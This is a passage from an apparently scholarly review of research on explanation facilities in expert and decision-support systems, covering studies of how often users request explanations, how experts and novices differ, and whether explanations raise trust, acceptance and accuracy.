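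A Belgian trial came closer to counting requests for explanation. Heselmans, Delvaux and colleagues (2020), in *Computerized clinical decision support system for diabetes in primary care*, studied EBMeDS, which matches patient records against a knowledge base and returns reminders, drug warnings and links to guidelines. Physicians could use a menu to disable a reminder, comment on it, rate its usefulness, or request details about it. The system displayed 322 different messages per practice per month in the first half-year and 354 in the second. Physicians used the menu functions 127 times over the first half-year and 120 times over the second.

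If those totals cover the 14 practices that the trial analysed in the EBMeDS group, physicians used the menu less than once for every 200 messages, and requesting details was only one of its four options. For the diabetes reminders, a small part of the messages, the log contains four ratings of usefulness and no requests for details in the whole year. Heselmans and colleagues warn that the software recorded use imperfectly and that they could not draw definite conclusions about it, though actual use could have been well above the recorded count and still low.

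Of the 14 physicians whom the researchers interviewed and included in the analysis, only one was dissatisfied with the system, and all but one said they would recommend it to colleagues. But when asked their main reason for neglecting reminders, five said the reminders were incorrect or irrelevant, and four said they lacked time. For example, a reminder to measure a patient's blood sugar might appear when the laboratory had just measured it but the result was not coded in a form the system could recognise. A physician who knew about the recent test would not need an explanation to reject the reminder. Some explanations therefore go unopened because the user is competent and the system is poor, and researchers cannot identify these cases from a log alone.

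Outside medicine, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are explanations always important?*, asked people about intelligent systems already in everyday use. The 21 people they interviewed tended to expect too little benefit from an explanation to justify the effort of viewing it. Another 14 people kept diaries for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries. The study covered "low-cost" systems, so this figure may not carry over to a loan or a prescription, and it measures how often people wanted explanations, not how often they opened them. The figure is also not necessarily too low. If a system is usually right, people could leave most explanations closed and lose nothing, provided they want one when the system is wrong.

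## Which kinds of explanation experts and novices chose

Several experiments sorted explanation requests by type and compared novices with experienced professionals, because a simple count does not distinguish a trainee looking up an unfamiliar term from a partner checking how the system reached its conclusion. The most informative experiments come from loan analysis and insolvency. In both fields, experience changed what people asked for, but the results differed on how many explanations experts want and how much explanations influence them.

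### The same content with and without links

Mao's experiment began with the criticism that expert systems could list their steps but lacked the general knowledge a user would need to make sense of them. Mao and Dhaliwal's *Use of hypertext to provide explanations in knowledge-based systems* describes a version of FINALYZER that supplies this knowledge through links. Some links run from the system's output to the deep knowledge behind it, so a user reading a conclusion about liquidity could go straight to a general account of liquidity. Others join related concepts and procedures. In *Enhancing explanations in knowledge-based systems with hypertext*, Mao, Benbasat and Dhaliwal (1996) argue that such links make explanations easier to understand and more relevant, because users can reach the background from the conclusion they are trying to interpret.

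Mao tested the idea by comparing hypertext with linear text. Hypertext users requested more deep explanations and chose a different mix of them. About 28% of deep requests were for How explanations with linear text, compared with 42% with hypertext. Since the total also rose, requests for How explanations must have grown by more than half. Combined requests for Why and Strategic explanations grew only if the total rose by more than about 24%.

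In FINALYZER, a How explanation of a concept is its definition, which may account for the shift. Someone who meets "asset turnover" halfway through a conclusion has to know what it means before reading on, but can find out later why it matters. Hypertext put the definition one step away at that moment, which Mao and Benbasat (1998), in *Contextualized access to knowledge*, call contextualized access. This fits the large share of deep requests that the hypertext group made while forming a judgement.

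Request counts are a poor guide to what people prefer. The two versions contained the same explanations, but the mix of requests changed with how users could access them.

Mao also found that hypertext significantly improved the accuracy of decisions. The additional deep explanations may explain this, but the experiment compared whole interfaces, so the links could also have helped in other ways, such as by reducing the need to search.

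### What the users were thinking

Mao asked participants to think aloud, and the records make it more plausible that the deep explanations helped. People could find a recommendation hard to understand when they lacked the background knowledge and had no way to get it. Deep explanations made the advice easier to follow, especially when it involved unfamiliar concepts.

Mao and Benbasat (2000), in *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems*, analysed think-aloud records and found that people asked for explanations when some of the system's output seemed anomalous and they had trouble making sense of it. This supports Gregor and Benbasat's view that anomalies prompt people to consult explanations, and click logs could not have provided this evidence. However, the study was exploratory, and people may work more carefully when thinking aloud than they would in silence.

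Users can also have trouble understanding a conclusion without suspecting that it is wrong. Suppose the system calls a firm's liquidity weak although one of its ratios has improved. A student might open the explanation to learn how both can be true, while an experienced analyst might open it to check a conclusion that looks mistaken. These results are therefore a reason to expect users to request explanations when the output puzzles them, whether or not it is wrong.

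Mao concluded from the records that experts and novices used explanations for different purposes. The professionals requested a much higher percentage of How explanations than the students did and lower percentages of Why and Strategic explanations. The students were specialising in accounting, so many of them could presumably define a ratio already. But they had not learned from practice which ratios matter to a lender or how one ratio relates to another, which Why and Strategic explanations cover.

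### Partners and trainees in insolvency

In *The Differential Use And Effect Of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006) objected that earlier researchers had relied on simulated systems, most of which gave explanations only after the advice. They used INSOLVE, a fully working system that also offers feedforward explanations and definitions.

INSOLVE advises on companies in financial distress. In Australia, where the researchers developed it, an accountant may take over such a company's management and must decide whether to close, sell or rebuild it. In about half of these cases, the accountant is liable for any losses the company makes while it keeps trading. INSOLVE's builders modelled the decision on the reasoning of 27 insolvency experts and checked the result with 17 others. For an earlier paper, *Explanation provision* (2004), Arnold, Clark and colleagues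 asked senior professionals to try the explanation facility, and the professionals' opinions of it were very positive.

In the 2006 experiment, 64 partners and managers and 82 senior and staff accountants used INSOLVE to make a complex judgement. The seniors counted as novices because a "senior" in an accounting firm ranks below a manager. The novices used feedforward explanations more than the experts did, and the experts were more likely to use feedback explanations. Novices also opened more definitions and more explanations of how to begin solving the problem, while experts opened more explanations of procedure. Arnold and colleagues wrote in their 2018 paper that the less experienced accountants wanted to know how to complete the task, while the experienced ones wanted to know why the system suggested a course of action and what information it had used.

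The same paper cites the 2006 experiment to support the claim that people make little use of explanations that take effort to reach. Senior professionals had praised the facility, but that did not guarantee that accountants would use it much. The differences between novices and experts may be based on fairly few requests per person.

Arnold and colleagues also found that users were more likely to follow INSOLVE's recommendations when the explanation facility was available. The more feedback explanations experts used, the more closely they followed the recommendations.

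The finding about availability is more reliable than the one about how many feedback explanations the experts opened, because the experts chose that number themselves. A partner who already agreed with the recommendation might have read several explanations to find wording for a report, and would have adhered without reading any. A sceptical partner could equally have read the reasoning and been persuaded by it.

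### Knowing facts and knowing procedures

Both research groups explain these choices with Anderson's distinction between declarative knowledge (knowing facts) and procedural knowledge (knowing how to do things). Arnold and colleagues use this distinction to classify INSOLVE's four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | What it contains | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The meaning of a term | Basic declarative |
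| Rule trace | How pieces of information enter the system's rules | More advanced declarative |
| Justification | Examples, and causal relationships between pieces of information | More advanced declarative |
| Strategic | How INSOLVE arrives at its decisions | Procedural |

A definition gives a new accountant a fact they lack. A partner already knows the facts and has a practised way of reaching a decision, so they would want to know whether INSOLVE reached its conclusion in the same way. This would also explain when each group used explanations. Facts are useful while users are still entering data, but users can compare the system's reasoning with their own only after it has reached a conclusion. If so, the novices' preferences for definitions and for feedforward explanations may be a single preference measured in two ways.

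The account is less predictive than it looks. Nah and Benbasat state that novices generally have declarative knowledge and lack procedural knowledge. If people asked for what they lacked, novices would ask for procedures, but they mostly asked for facts. Nah and Benbasat reply, in effect, that facts influence novices because novices rely on them to solve problems. Arnold and colleagues add that people learn facts first and build procedures on them. Both explanations imply that people ask for what they can use, which is reasonable, but it is hard to say in advance what a given person can use. The novices' interest in how to begin suggests that they also wanted some elementary procedural help.

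Mao's professionals may not fit the account. If their extra How requests were about FINALYZER's conclusions, the professionals resemble the insolvency partners who wanted feedback explanations. But if the requests were about concepts, the professionals were looking up definitions, as novices did in the INSOLVE experiment.

A professional might open a definition to verify a figure, because analysts calculate some ratios in more than one way (return on assets, for example, can use profit before or after interest) and the professional has to know which version the system used. A student would read the same definition to learn what the ratio is. The type of explanation people open is therefore weak evidence of why they want it, and the think-aloud records are better evidence of their reasons than the counts.

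### Where the studies disagree about experts

Expertise made no difference to the proportion of explanations that Dhaliwal's participants used, but Mao and Benbasat found that novices and professionals differed in both the extent and nature of their use. According to Nah and Benbasat, Mao and Benbasat found in a 2001 paper that novices requested more deep explanations than experts did. These results could all be true, because the totals may be about equal if novices open more explanations of concepts and experts open more explanations of conclusions.

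Findings conflict more sharply on how explanations affect experts. In that 2001 paper, the system's knowledge influenced novices more than experts, and novices' decisions ended up closer to those of the analysts whose knowledge went into the system. Nah and Benbasat found much the same in groups. They had 18 loan professionals and 27 students rate six aspects of the Canacom loan from 1 to 10, first alone and then in groups of three with FINALYZER. They added up the distances between each group's six ratings and those of the source analysts.

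The professionals and the students started about equally far from the analysts. After using the system, the student groups were 4.9 points away on average and the professional groups 6.8. The students had moved 4.3 points closer and the professionals only 1.7, a shift that fell just short of statistical significance. The students also rated the system as more useful. There were only six groups of professionals and nine of students, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the direction agrees with the 2001 result.

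Insolvency experts who used more feedback explanations showed greater adherence than experts who used fewer, whereas Nah and Benbasat compared experts with novices. Both results could hold if experts are generally harder to persuade than novices but still give way when they read an account of the reasoning. The settings also differed. The loan professionals worked alongside colleagues, and Nah and Benbasat counted students as novices, while INSOLVE's novices were practising accountants, so a gap between students and professionals need not reappear between staff and partners.

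The loan studies compared participants' ratings with those of the source analysts, and that standard is also open to question. The professionals had an average of 13 years' experience in financial analysis, yet before they saw the system their ratings were no closer to the analysts' than the students' were. Nah and Benbasat take this as a sign that the students knew the field. It could equally mean that the case had no single right answer, and that the standard was only what six analysts had settled on after two rounds of revising their scores. If so, the professionals whose ratings moved less were keeping to a defensible opinion of their own.

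### Popular explanations and helpful ones

How often people choose a type of explanation reflects how much they expect it to help. Comparing people who opened it with people who didn't won't show whether it helped. Suppose, with invented figures, that accountants who know every term in a case judge it correctly 80% of the time, while those who don't are right 60% of the time, or 70% after reading the definitions. If everyone who needs the definitions reads them and no one else does, readers will be 70% accurate and non-readers 80%. The definitions will seem to reduce accuracy, although they raised it by ten percentage points among the people who read them.

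The insolvency novices tended to choose feedforward explanations. In Dhaliwal's experiment, greater use of these explanations was associated with higher ratings of usefulness but not with greater accuracy. Subject to the caution above, novices may therefore be drawn to a kind of explanation that they like but that does little to improve their decisions.

In contrast, Mao found that hypertext increased the use of deep explanations, which contain the same sort of general knowledge as feedforward ones, and that accuracy improved. The difference may be due to when people read the explanations. A paragraph on asset turnover is easy to skim and forget if users see it before the analysis begins, but it is more likely to affect their judgement if they read it because a conclusion about asset turnover made no sense to them. If timing does explain the difference, moving the paragraph could help more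 than rewriting it. However, none of these experiments varied only the timing, so this is a conjecture.

To find out whether a type helps, researchers have to decide who gets it. Nakatsu and Benbasat (2003), in *Improving the explanatory power of knowledge-based systems*, did this with two features at once. One was deep explanations, in the form of text on the domain principles behind the system's recommendations. The other was a graphical hierarchy, a diagram of how the system's rules fit together, which in a loan system might show the decision at the top, judgements such as liquidity below it, and ratios at the bottom. Combining the features gave four versions of the system:

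| | Without deep explanations | With deep explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flat interface | Neither feature | Deep explanations only |
| Hierarchical interface | Hierarchy only | Both features |

The flat interface contained the same information as the hierarchical one, so any difference in results would come from the display. A computer logged participants' actions as they worked on a series of tasks, and the researchers used the logs to reconstruct how each person had approached the problems. They measured performance and time, and asked about preferences separately in short written questions.

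The added features improved performance only on certain tasks. People were also more likely to adopt the correct strategy for a problem when they had the right support for it. Nakatsu and Benbasat interpret this as task-technology fit, meaning that a tool helps when it suits the task. For example, a hierarchy ought to help someone find which facts could reverse a conclusion, because the diagram shows how the facts lead to it. Someone who must decide whether a rule suits an unusual firm needs the principle behind the rule, which a diagram of the rules does not contain.

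Nakatsu, in *Enhancing the explanatory power of intelligent, model-based interfaces*, treats the content of an explanation and the interface that presents it as separate components, each of which a designer can improve. On this evidence, ranking explanation types by how often people open them, or even by how much they help on average, would be of limited use to a designer who did not know the task. Such a ranking may also differ from one based on persuasive effect, in which the auditors in the 1995 experiment put justifications first.

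People who choose their own explanations may also choose badly. In the three-day INSOLVE training, Arnold and colleagues also varied whether the screen grouped the concepts as experts do or listed them alphabetically. With the alphabetical screen, accountants who selected their own explanations arranged the concepts slightly less like experts after the training than before it (a change of -0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1), while those who received explanations automatically moved slightly closer to the experts' arrangement (+0.018). The evidence is weak, because the overall advantage of automatic explanations was significant only at the 10% level, but it does not support the idea that novices know which explanations will teach them most.

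Explanations of any kind seem to help novices only to a limited extent. The University of Melbourne's *Insolvency & Intelligent Systems Research* page, which looks back over two decades of work with INSOLVE, reports that experiments did not support the expectation that novices could perform like experts by using such a system. A definition can help a staff accountant understand a recommendation to keep a company trading, but recognizing that the recommendation is wrong for this company may require the experience that the system was supposed to replace.

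## Whether explanations made users accept and trust the advice

Researchers measured the effect of explanations on users' acceptance and trust in different ways. Some used a questionnaire to ask users how far they trusted the system (*stated trust*). Some asked users how strongly they believed a particular conclusion before and after seeing an explanation (*change of belief*). Others compared users' final decisions with the system's advice (*adherence*). Papers often call any of these "acceptance", although a user can score high on one and low on another.

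Suppose an expert system warns an auditor that a client may be unable to pay its debts. After reading the explanation, the auditor might raise their estimate of that risk from 20% to 40% but still approve the accounts, because 40% is too low for them to act on. Another auditor might think the system is poor but follow the warning anyway, because they would have to justify ignoring it if the client failed.

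Research on how people take advice suggests that such gaps are common. Gönül and colleagues, who review some of it, report that decision makers can tell good advisers from bad ones fairly well but do not use the advice very effectively. People also accept advice partly to share responsibility for a decision and partly because they are reluctant to reject help altogether, and they can do so for either reason without believing the advice.

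Relatively few papers set out mainly to test explanations. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, searched four databases in 2016 and kept 217 papers on explanations in expert systems and other programs that give advice. They classed 101 as proposing a technique, 89 as describing a tool, and only 22 as evaluations. Some of the technique and tool papers may also include tests, but the field put more work into producing explanations than into finding out how they affected users.

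### Auditors' beliefs before and after an explanation

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Richard Ye and Paul Johnson describe an auditing experiment in which twenty auditors, ten experts and ten novices, evaluated the conclusions of a simulated diagnostic system. The auditors rated their belief in a conclusion before and after seeing a trace, a justification or a strategic explanation. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to them, and justifications changed their beliefs most.

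Measuring belief twice makes each auditor their own comparison, so it matters less that some people trust computers more than others do. But when an experimenter asks a question, gives a reason and then repeats the question, participants may suspect that they ought to change their answer. This could inflate the apparent effect of explanations in general. It is less of a problem for the finding that justifications persuade more than traces, because both give the same hint.

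With only twenty people, the size of any effect is very uncertain. If 15 of the 20 moved towards the system's conclusion (an invented figure), the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such auditors who would do so would run from about 51% to 91%. Comparing experts with novices is even harder. If eight of ten novices moved and only four of ten experts did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. A sample this small can detect a large and consistent difference between explanation types, but it cannot show that experts and novices respond alike.

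Everett's experiment, which had a much larger sample of 260 students, supports the ranking. Facts helped the students clarify the advice, traces helped them duplicate the reasoning, and justifications led them to approve the advice. Everett concluded that users' acceptance of an expert system may depend on whether it offers justifications. The students were working on a manufacturing problem, so the advantage of justifications does not seem limited to auditing.

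A student who can reproduce the system's reasoning from a trace can find a mistake in it, whereas one who ratifies the advice after reading a justification has decided that it sounds right. If traces are better for reproducing the reasoning and justifications for getting users to ratify the advice, a builder who chooses explanations by how much they increase acceptance will tend to choose the kind that is less useful for checking the steps. But while a justification can lead a less careful reader to agree, it can also help a careful reader object, because it contains the information needed to see that a rule does not fit the case, as with MYCIN's rule on tetracycline.

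### The explanation effect

Psychologists have another account of why explanations persuade, called the explanation effect. When people explain why something might happen, they come to think it more likely, even though they have learned nothing new. For example, a loan officer who has to explain why a healthy-looking firm might default next year will think of its dependence on one customer, or of a rival's new product. If someone then asks for the probability of default, the officer will give a higher estimate, because the reasons for failure come to mind more easily than the reasons for survival.

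An expert system might produce the same effect by giving users a ready-made explanation. Laurie Swinney tested this with 41 auditors in a 1995 paper, *The explanation facility and the explanation effect*. The auditors' agreement shifted only after the system gave explanations that supported an unfavourable conclusion.

This is partial support at best. If explaining any outcome makes it seem more likely, favourable explanations should have influenced the auditors too. The one-sided result suggests that something about auditing also played a part.

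Accountability is a plausible explanation for auditors' reliance on expert systems. Swinney (1999), *Consideration of the social context of auditors’ reliance on expert system output*, starts from the idea that people who must answer for a judgement often choose one they are reasonably confident others will accept. Auditors answer to their firm, and may regard an expert system's output as acceptable because experts supplied the knowledge behind it. Accounting firms are also conservative, so auditors should feel safer endorsing bad news about a client than good news. In the experiment, auditors evaluated loan loss reserves, the money a bank sets aside for loans it expects borrowers not to repay. They relied too much on the system, and more on its negative output than its positive output.

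The 1999 experiment concerned the system's output, and its result can be accounted for without an explanation effect. Auditors may be more willing to believe bad news, in which case the negative explanations of 1995 supported conclusions they were already inclined to accept. If the explanation effect is at work, a system could counteract it by also explaining why the opposite conclusion might be true, as the rebuttal in Toulmin's model would. If auditors are instead protecting themselves, a second explanation would probably change little, because the first conclusion would still be safer to sign.

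On either account, auditors would be least likely to catch a mistake when the system was too pessimistic and explained its advice well. Such mistakes can do harm even if nobody blames the auditor, because a bank that sets aside too much for bad loans has less to lend.

### Forecasts with invented reasons

Gönül and colleagues studied a system whose advice was a number, so they could measure precisely how closely users followed it. They gave 116 business students at Bilkent University in Ankara a booklet with 30 graphs of stock prices. Each graph came with a forecast of the next week's price (the point forecast), a range meant to contain that price 95% of the time (the interval forecast), and an explanation. Students could keep or change each forecast, and the researchers treated smaller and rarer changes as greater acceptance.

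In the sample form, a stock has climbed to 4,276 lira, and the system forecasts a fall to 3,630. According to the explanation, the stock rose too much because of a new government subsidy and will drop. The researchers varied the explanations' length and confidence. Short versions took up about a line, and long ones took up four or five. Confident versions used words like "certainly" and "definitely", while hesitant ones used "may" and "possibly". Each student saw one of the four combinations throughout.

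Students changed 43% of the point forecasts. Neither the length of the explanations nor how confidently they were worded affected how often students changed a forecast or by how much. The researchers had expected long explanations to persuade more than short ones, and confident explanations more than hesitant ones.

The students changed 55% of the interval forecasts, and here the combination of length and wording made a small difference. Students who read long, confident explanations altered the interval's width by 13.7% on average, compared with 15.9% to 16.9% in the other three groups. For the 2,200-lira interval on the sample form, that is a change of about 300 lira instead of 350 to 370. The abstract's claim that long and confident explanations were more effective depends on this difference.

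The experiment's statistical tests treated the 3,480 forecasts as independent, although they came from 116 people, and a student who widens one interval is likely to widen others. Treating such forecasts as independent makes chance differences look significant. The paper's counts of interval and point forecasts also don't match its stated group sizes in three of the four groups, so some of the results may be mislabelled. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a confident tone makes people follow advice.

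The experiment also cannot show whether having an explanation increases adherence, because every student received one. Gönül and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting study that did address this, presented by Michael Lawrence and others in 2001. It used two kinds of explanation, a technical one about the forecasting method and a managerial one about what the forecast meant for the series. Either kind made people more likely to accept the forecast and increased their confidence.

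The most striking figures come from 47 of the students, who also rated how helpful or misleading each explanation was.

| Student's rating of the explanation | Point forecasts changed | Interval forecasts changed | Average error of the final point forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 54.8% | 63.0% | 26.6% |
| No real value | 41.3% | 50.8% | 19.8% |
| Helpful | 26.9% | 41.1% | 16.0% |

Students changed only half as many point forecasts when they found the explanation helpful as when they found it misleading, and their final forecasts were more accurate. Gönül and colleagues infer that an explanation's persuasiveness depends much more on how informative it seems than on its length or tone. This may be right, but agreeing with a forecast could also make its explanation seem helpful. A student who already expected the price to fall would probably find an explanation of the fall helpful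 and leave the forecast alone, while a student who expected a rise would call the same explanation misleading. Only an experiment that assigned better and worse explanations to the same forecasts could separate these possibilities.

The students also could not have learned anything true from the explanations about why the prices had moved, because the researchers had generated the series from a trend and random noise and presented them as real stock prices. There had been no subsidy, and the forecasts would not have accounted for one, because a standard formula calculated them from past prices alone. The students still rated the explanations as somewhat helpful on average.

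Unlike a MYCIN trace, which correctly reported what the program had done, these explanations were invented and had no connection with how the forecast was produced. Students who approved of them still accepted more of the advice. When those students did better by keeping the forecast, it was presumably because the formula predicted prices better than their own adjustments did.

### Trust in a shopping adviser

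Online shopping advisers ask customers what they need and recommend products. Customers have to consider whether such a program can recommend well and whether it serves them or the shop. Wang and Benbasat (2007), in *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, therefore divided trust into three beliefs: that the adviser can do its job well (*competence*), that it acts in the customer's interest (*benevolence*), and that it is honest and keeps to acceptable principles (*integrity*).

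They built an adviser, ran a laboratory experiment with it, and found that different explanations strengthened different beliefs.

| Explanation | What it might cover for a camera | Beliefs it strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| How | How the customer's answers led to this model | Competence and benevolence |
| Why | Why the adviser asks what the customer will photograph | Benevolence |
| Trade-off | What the customer gives up in picture quality by paying less | Integrity |

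A single trust score would have hidden this pattern. The pattern also partly answers the doubt that questionnaires measure only how much people like a system. Justifications led Everett's students to rate even ease of use higher, which suggests that people who like a system tend to rate it highly on everything. If questionnaires measured only this tendency, each kind of explanation should have raised all three beliefs together.

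An account of the adviser's reasoning would understandably make it seem competent. The account also made the adviser seem more benevolent, perhaps because customers who saw a recommendation follow from their own answers thought the adviser was acting in their interest. But a shop could program an adviser to recommend the camera with the highest profit margin among those that fit the customer's answers, and leave this out of the explanation. Customers would probably trust that adviser just as much, because they would read the same account of how their answers led to the camera.

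Wang's 2005 thesis, *Design of trustworthy online recommendation agents*, from which the experiment came, reports that this kind of trust increased people's intention to adopt an adviser, both directly and by making the adviser seem more useful. Benbasat and Wang (2005), in *Trust In and Adoption of Online Recommendation Agents*, found that customers treated the advisers as "social actors" and attributed human characteristics to them, including benevolence and integrity. A program has no goodwill towards anyone, so users who rate it highly for benevolence are really guessing about the people who built and own it, and an explanation of one recommendation is poor evidence about those people.

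The 2007 experiment measured customers' initial beliefs. They had not yet bought a recommended product and found out whether it suited them, so they had little to judge the adviser by except its explanations and general look. Experience should matter more as it accumulates. *Empirical Assessment of Alternative Designs for Enhancing Different Types of Trusting Beliefs* (Wang and Benbasat, 2016) examined reasons for trust that come from using an adviser, including the quality of its advice and the effort it seems to demand. Auditors and loan officers who use one system for years also build up such experience, provided that they find out when its advice was wrong. Loan officers usually never find out whether an applicant the bank refused would have repaid the loan.

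### Explanations that match the user's own

An explanation may also persuade because it resembles the user's own reasoning. Giboney, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *User acceptance of knowledge-based system recommendations*, tested this in a scenario about detecting deception, as border guards must when they question travellers. They compared explanations by how well each fitted the reasons users themselves would rely on.

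Cognitive fit theory holds that people process information more easily when its form suits the way they are thinking about the problem, so it predicts that a well-fitting explanation will have more influence and take less time to evaluate. Person-environment fit theory predicts that people will spend more time on an explanation that suits them. Well-fitting explanations did influence people more, as cognitive fit theory predicts, but people took longer to evaluate them, as person-environment fit theory predicts.

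The extra time is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that users weren't simply accepting whatever sounded familiar. But it isn't evidence that they were looking for faults. People may spend longer on an argument because they enjoy seeing their own view confirmed, or because a familiar reason brings more examples to mind.

The task, detecting deception, makes this result more worrying. Giboney and colleagues note that people detect deception correctly only about half the time, so the reasons they rely on cannot be very good. If a guard believes that liars avoid eye contact, an explanation that mentions eye contact will fit the guard's thinking, while one that cites an unfamiliar but more reliable sign will not. If fit increases influence, the guard will give more weight to the explanation based on the weaker sign. A designer who tailored explanations to users to overcome their resistance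 would then reinforce the judgement that the system was supposed to improve.

Explanations that match how users reason are probably less harmful where that reasoning is sound. An insolvency partner with decades of practice has better reasons for a judgement than most people have for suspecting a stranger of lying, and an explanation in the partner's terms would make it easier to compare the system's reasoning with the partner's own. So the advice to suit explanations to users is reasonable for experts in fields where expertise is real, but risky elsewhere.

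Explanations can also be too vague for users to engage with. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) studied auditors who received evidence about a complex estimate from either a human specialist or a computer system. When the explanation was less specific, the auditors thought it through less, and their judgements showed signs of algorithm aversion, a tendency to give advice less weight because it comes from a machine. This agrees with Gregor and Benbasat's recommendation that explanations should be specific to the case. It also suggests that vague explanations may lead users to discount advice because it comes from a machine, which is as poor a reason as following it because it sounds expert.

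### Acceptance of right and wrong advice

Writers who recommend explanation facilities have sometimes counted adherence as a benefit in itself. In *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems*, Darlington complains that the healthcare literature has largely ignored explanation since the mid-1980s, and cites research showing that users are more likely to follow an expert system's recommendations when it has an explanation facility. The accountants who used INSOLVE behaved this way. But following more recommendations helps a physician only if the additional recommendations are good. Nunes and Jannach distinguish between explanations that improve a user's decision and those that simply steer the user towards a certain option.

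An average change in belief cannot distinguish these possibilities. In a hypothetical experiment, users rate their belief in 20 conclusions, 16 right and 4 wrong. The table gives invented results for three styles of explanation, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Style of explanation | Change for the 16 right conclusions | Change for the 4 wrong conclusions | Average change over all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
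| Equally convincing throughout | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Exposes mistakes | +20 | −30 | +10 |
| Most convincing when wrong | +5 | +30 | +10 |

An experimenter who reported only the last column would find the three styles equally persuasive. But the builders of expert systems had hoped for explanations that expose mistakes, and those in the bottom row would be dangerous. An experimenter who picked the style with the largest average would choose any style that raised belief by 11 points in every case over the one that exposes mistakes.

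Adherence has the same problem. A user who follows 18 of 20 recommendations may have rejected two bad ones or two good ones, and the count is the same. With both measures, including some wrong advice helps only if the researcher reports the results for it separately.

It is harder to tell whether stated trust is justified, because a questionnaire usually produces one rating of the whole system. A customer who rates a shopping adviser six out of seven for competence may be correct, if the adviser is usually right, or mistaken, if it is usually wrong. A researcher could compare ratings across advisers of known quality to see whether the better ones earned more trust. That would show whether people trust the right systems, but not whether they can tell when a system they rightly trust has made a mistake, which is what a supervisor of a fairly reliable system most needs to do.

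Telling right advice from wrong also requires a correct answer to compare it with. Forecasters get one when the week ends, and experimenters studying deception can know who lied. In auditing and the similar fields Ye and Johnson had in mind, a correct answer is seldom available. An employer in these fields may have no quick way to assess an expert system except to ask whether its users accept the advice, and persuasive explanations would increase acceptance whether or not the advice was right.

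## Whether explanations made decisions more accurate

In several experiments on explanations, the system's advice was always correct. Users who followed it scored well whether or not they understood it, so these experiments cannot show whether explanations help users catch mistakes.

### Anaesthesia cases with and without explanations

In *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, Suermondt and Cooper tested explanations on people interpreting emergencies during surgery. The participants used ALARM, a program that helps anaesthetists interpret their monitors. ALARM is a Bayesian belief network, which represents knowledge as variables linked by probabilities. Its 37 variables describe the heart and lungs, and it uses the monitor readings to calculate how likely each of several emergencies is. ALARM doesn't use rules, so it can't print a chain of them as MYCIN did. A second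 program, INSITE, explained ALARM's conclusions by showing which findings supported a diagnosis, which counted against it, and how each finding had its effect.

Six residents (doctors in specialist training) and seven fourth-year medical students each read ten short cases. For each case, they listed the diagnoses they were considering and what they would do next, then consulted the computer and answered the same questions again. They saw only ALARM's conclusions in half of the cases, and could also ask INSITE for explanations in the other half. Suermondt and Cooper randomly assigned people and cases to the two conditions, producing 65 case readings without explanations and 65 with them. An anaesthetist who had worked on neither program judged which diagnoses were correct.

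| Change after consulting the computer | Readings without explanations | Readings with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses took up a larger share of the list | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong diagnoses took up a smaller share of the list | 13 | 16 |
| The list gained at least one new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| The participant seemed more confident | 19 | 31 |
| The participant seemed less confident | 10 | 4 |

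The explanations mainly stopped people from adding wrong diagnoses, and did little to make them remove wrong ones already on the list. Participants added wrong diagnoses after seeing ALARM's conclusions, which is odd because ALARM ranked the right diagnosis first in every case. Perhaps some copied a less likely emergency from the screen, and INSITE would have shown them how little evidence supported it.

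Suermondt and Cooper report p-values of 0.01 for the first row and 0.03 for the third. Those figures match a one-sided test, which tests only whether explanations help. A two-sided test, which also tests whether they harm, gives about 0.03 and 0.06. Both tests treat the 130 readings as independent, although they came from 13 people. Three of the six readings in the first row came from students and three from residents, so at least two people were involved, but two careless people could have produced most of the difference. Suermondt and Cooper describe the study as a pilot.

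The result for confidence is also uncertain. The same anaesthetist informally judged confidence from the participants' planned actions, considering how difficult and invasive each was. Participants also chose one of four options, from continuing to monitor the patient to treating the problem. On that simpler measure, confidence rose in 24 readings with explanations and 20 without, which is not a significant difference.

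Participants also rated how well ALARM's model captured the case. They gave it a poor rating in 24 readings with explanations and 14 without, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.10). Suermondt and Cooper suggest that the explanations revealed how many possibilities the model left out. If the difference is real, the explanations made people more aware of the program's limits and more confident when they acted after consulting it.

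### When agreeing with the system counts as being right

Suermondt and Cooper did not want to mislead the participants, so they checked beforehand that ALARM reached a reasonable conclusion in all ten cases. They acknowledge that better performance therefore meant closer agreement with the program. In the experiment, explanations increased agreement more than the conclusions alone did, but a participant who believed whatever INSITE displayed would have scored as well as one who checked it carefully. Suermondt and Cooper leave open whether explanations of a misleading conclusion would create false confidence or help users reject it.

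The FINALYZER experiments have a similar problem, because the researchers treated the source analysts' agreed ratings as the correct answers. In Nah and Benbasat's experiment, the student groups' average distance from those ratings was 4.9, or about 0.8 points per question on the ten-point scale. The professional groups' average distance was 6.8, or about 1.1 points per question. The students were therefore closer to the ratings by about a third of a point per question.

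"Congruence" is a good name for this measure, because it records how closely users came to share the source analysts' opinion. Suppose the analysts had rated the firm's liquidity at 7 when it deserved a 4, and FINALYZER's analysis therefore supported a 7. A group that moved from 4 to 7 would improve its score by three points, and a group that stayed at 4 would seem to have resisted good advice. Nobody could check the analysts' ratings against what happened to the firm, because Canacom was fictional.

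The professionals also disagreed more with one another than the students did. After the group session, the three members of each group rated the firm again individually. Summed over the six questions, the professionals' ratings differed from their own group's by an average of 9.7 points, and the students' by 4.9. Before using the system, the professional and student groups had shown similar levels of internal agreement. Nah and Benbasat attribute the later difference to experts' attachment to their own judgements, but the professionals may also have disagreed because the case had no single right answer.

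The analysts had long experience, so their consensus is still a reasonable standard, and a student who moves towards it has probably improved. But the measure cannot show whether explanations help users recognise the system's errors, because it counts every departure from the analysts as an error by the user. The gains in accuracy that Dhaliwal and Mao reported came from versions of the same system, so they may also be partly gains in agreement.

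### Having explanations and choosing to read them

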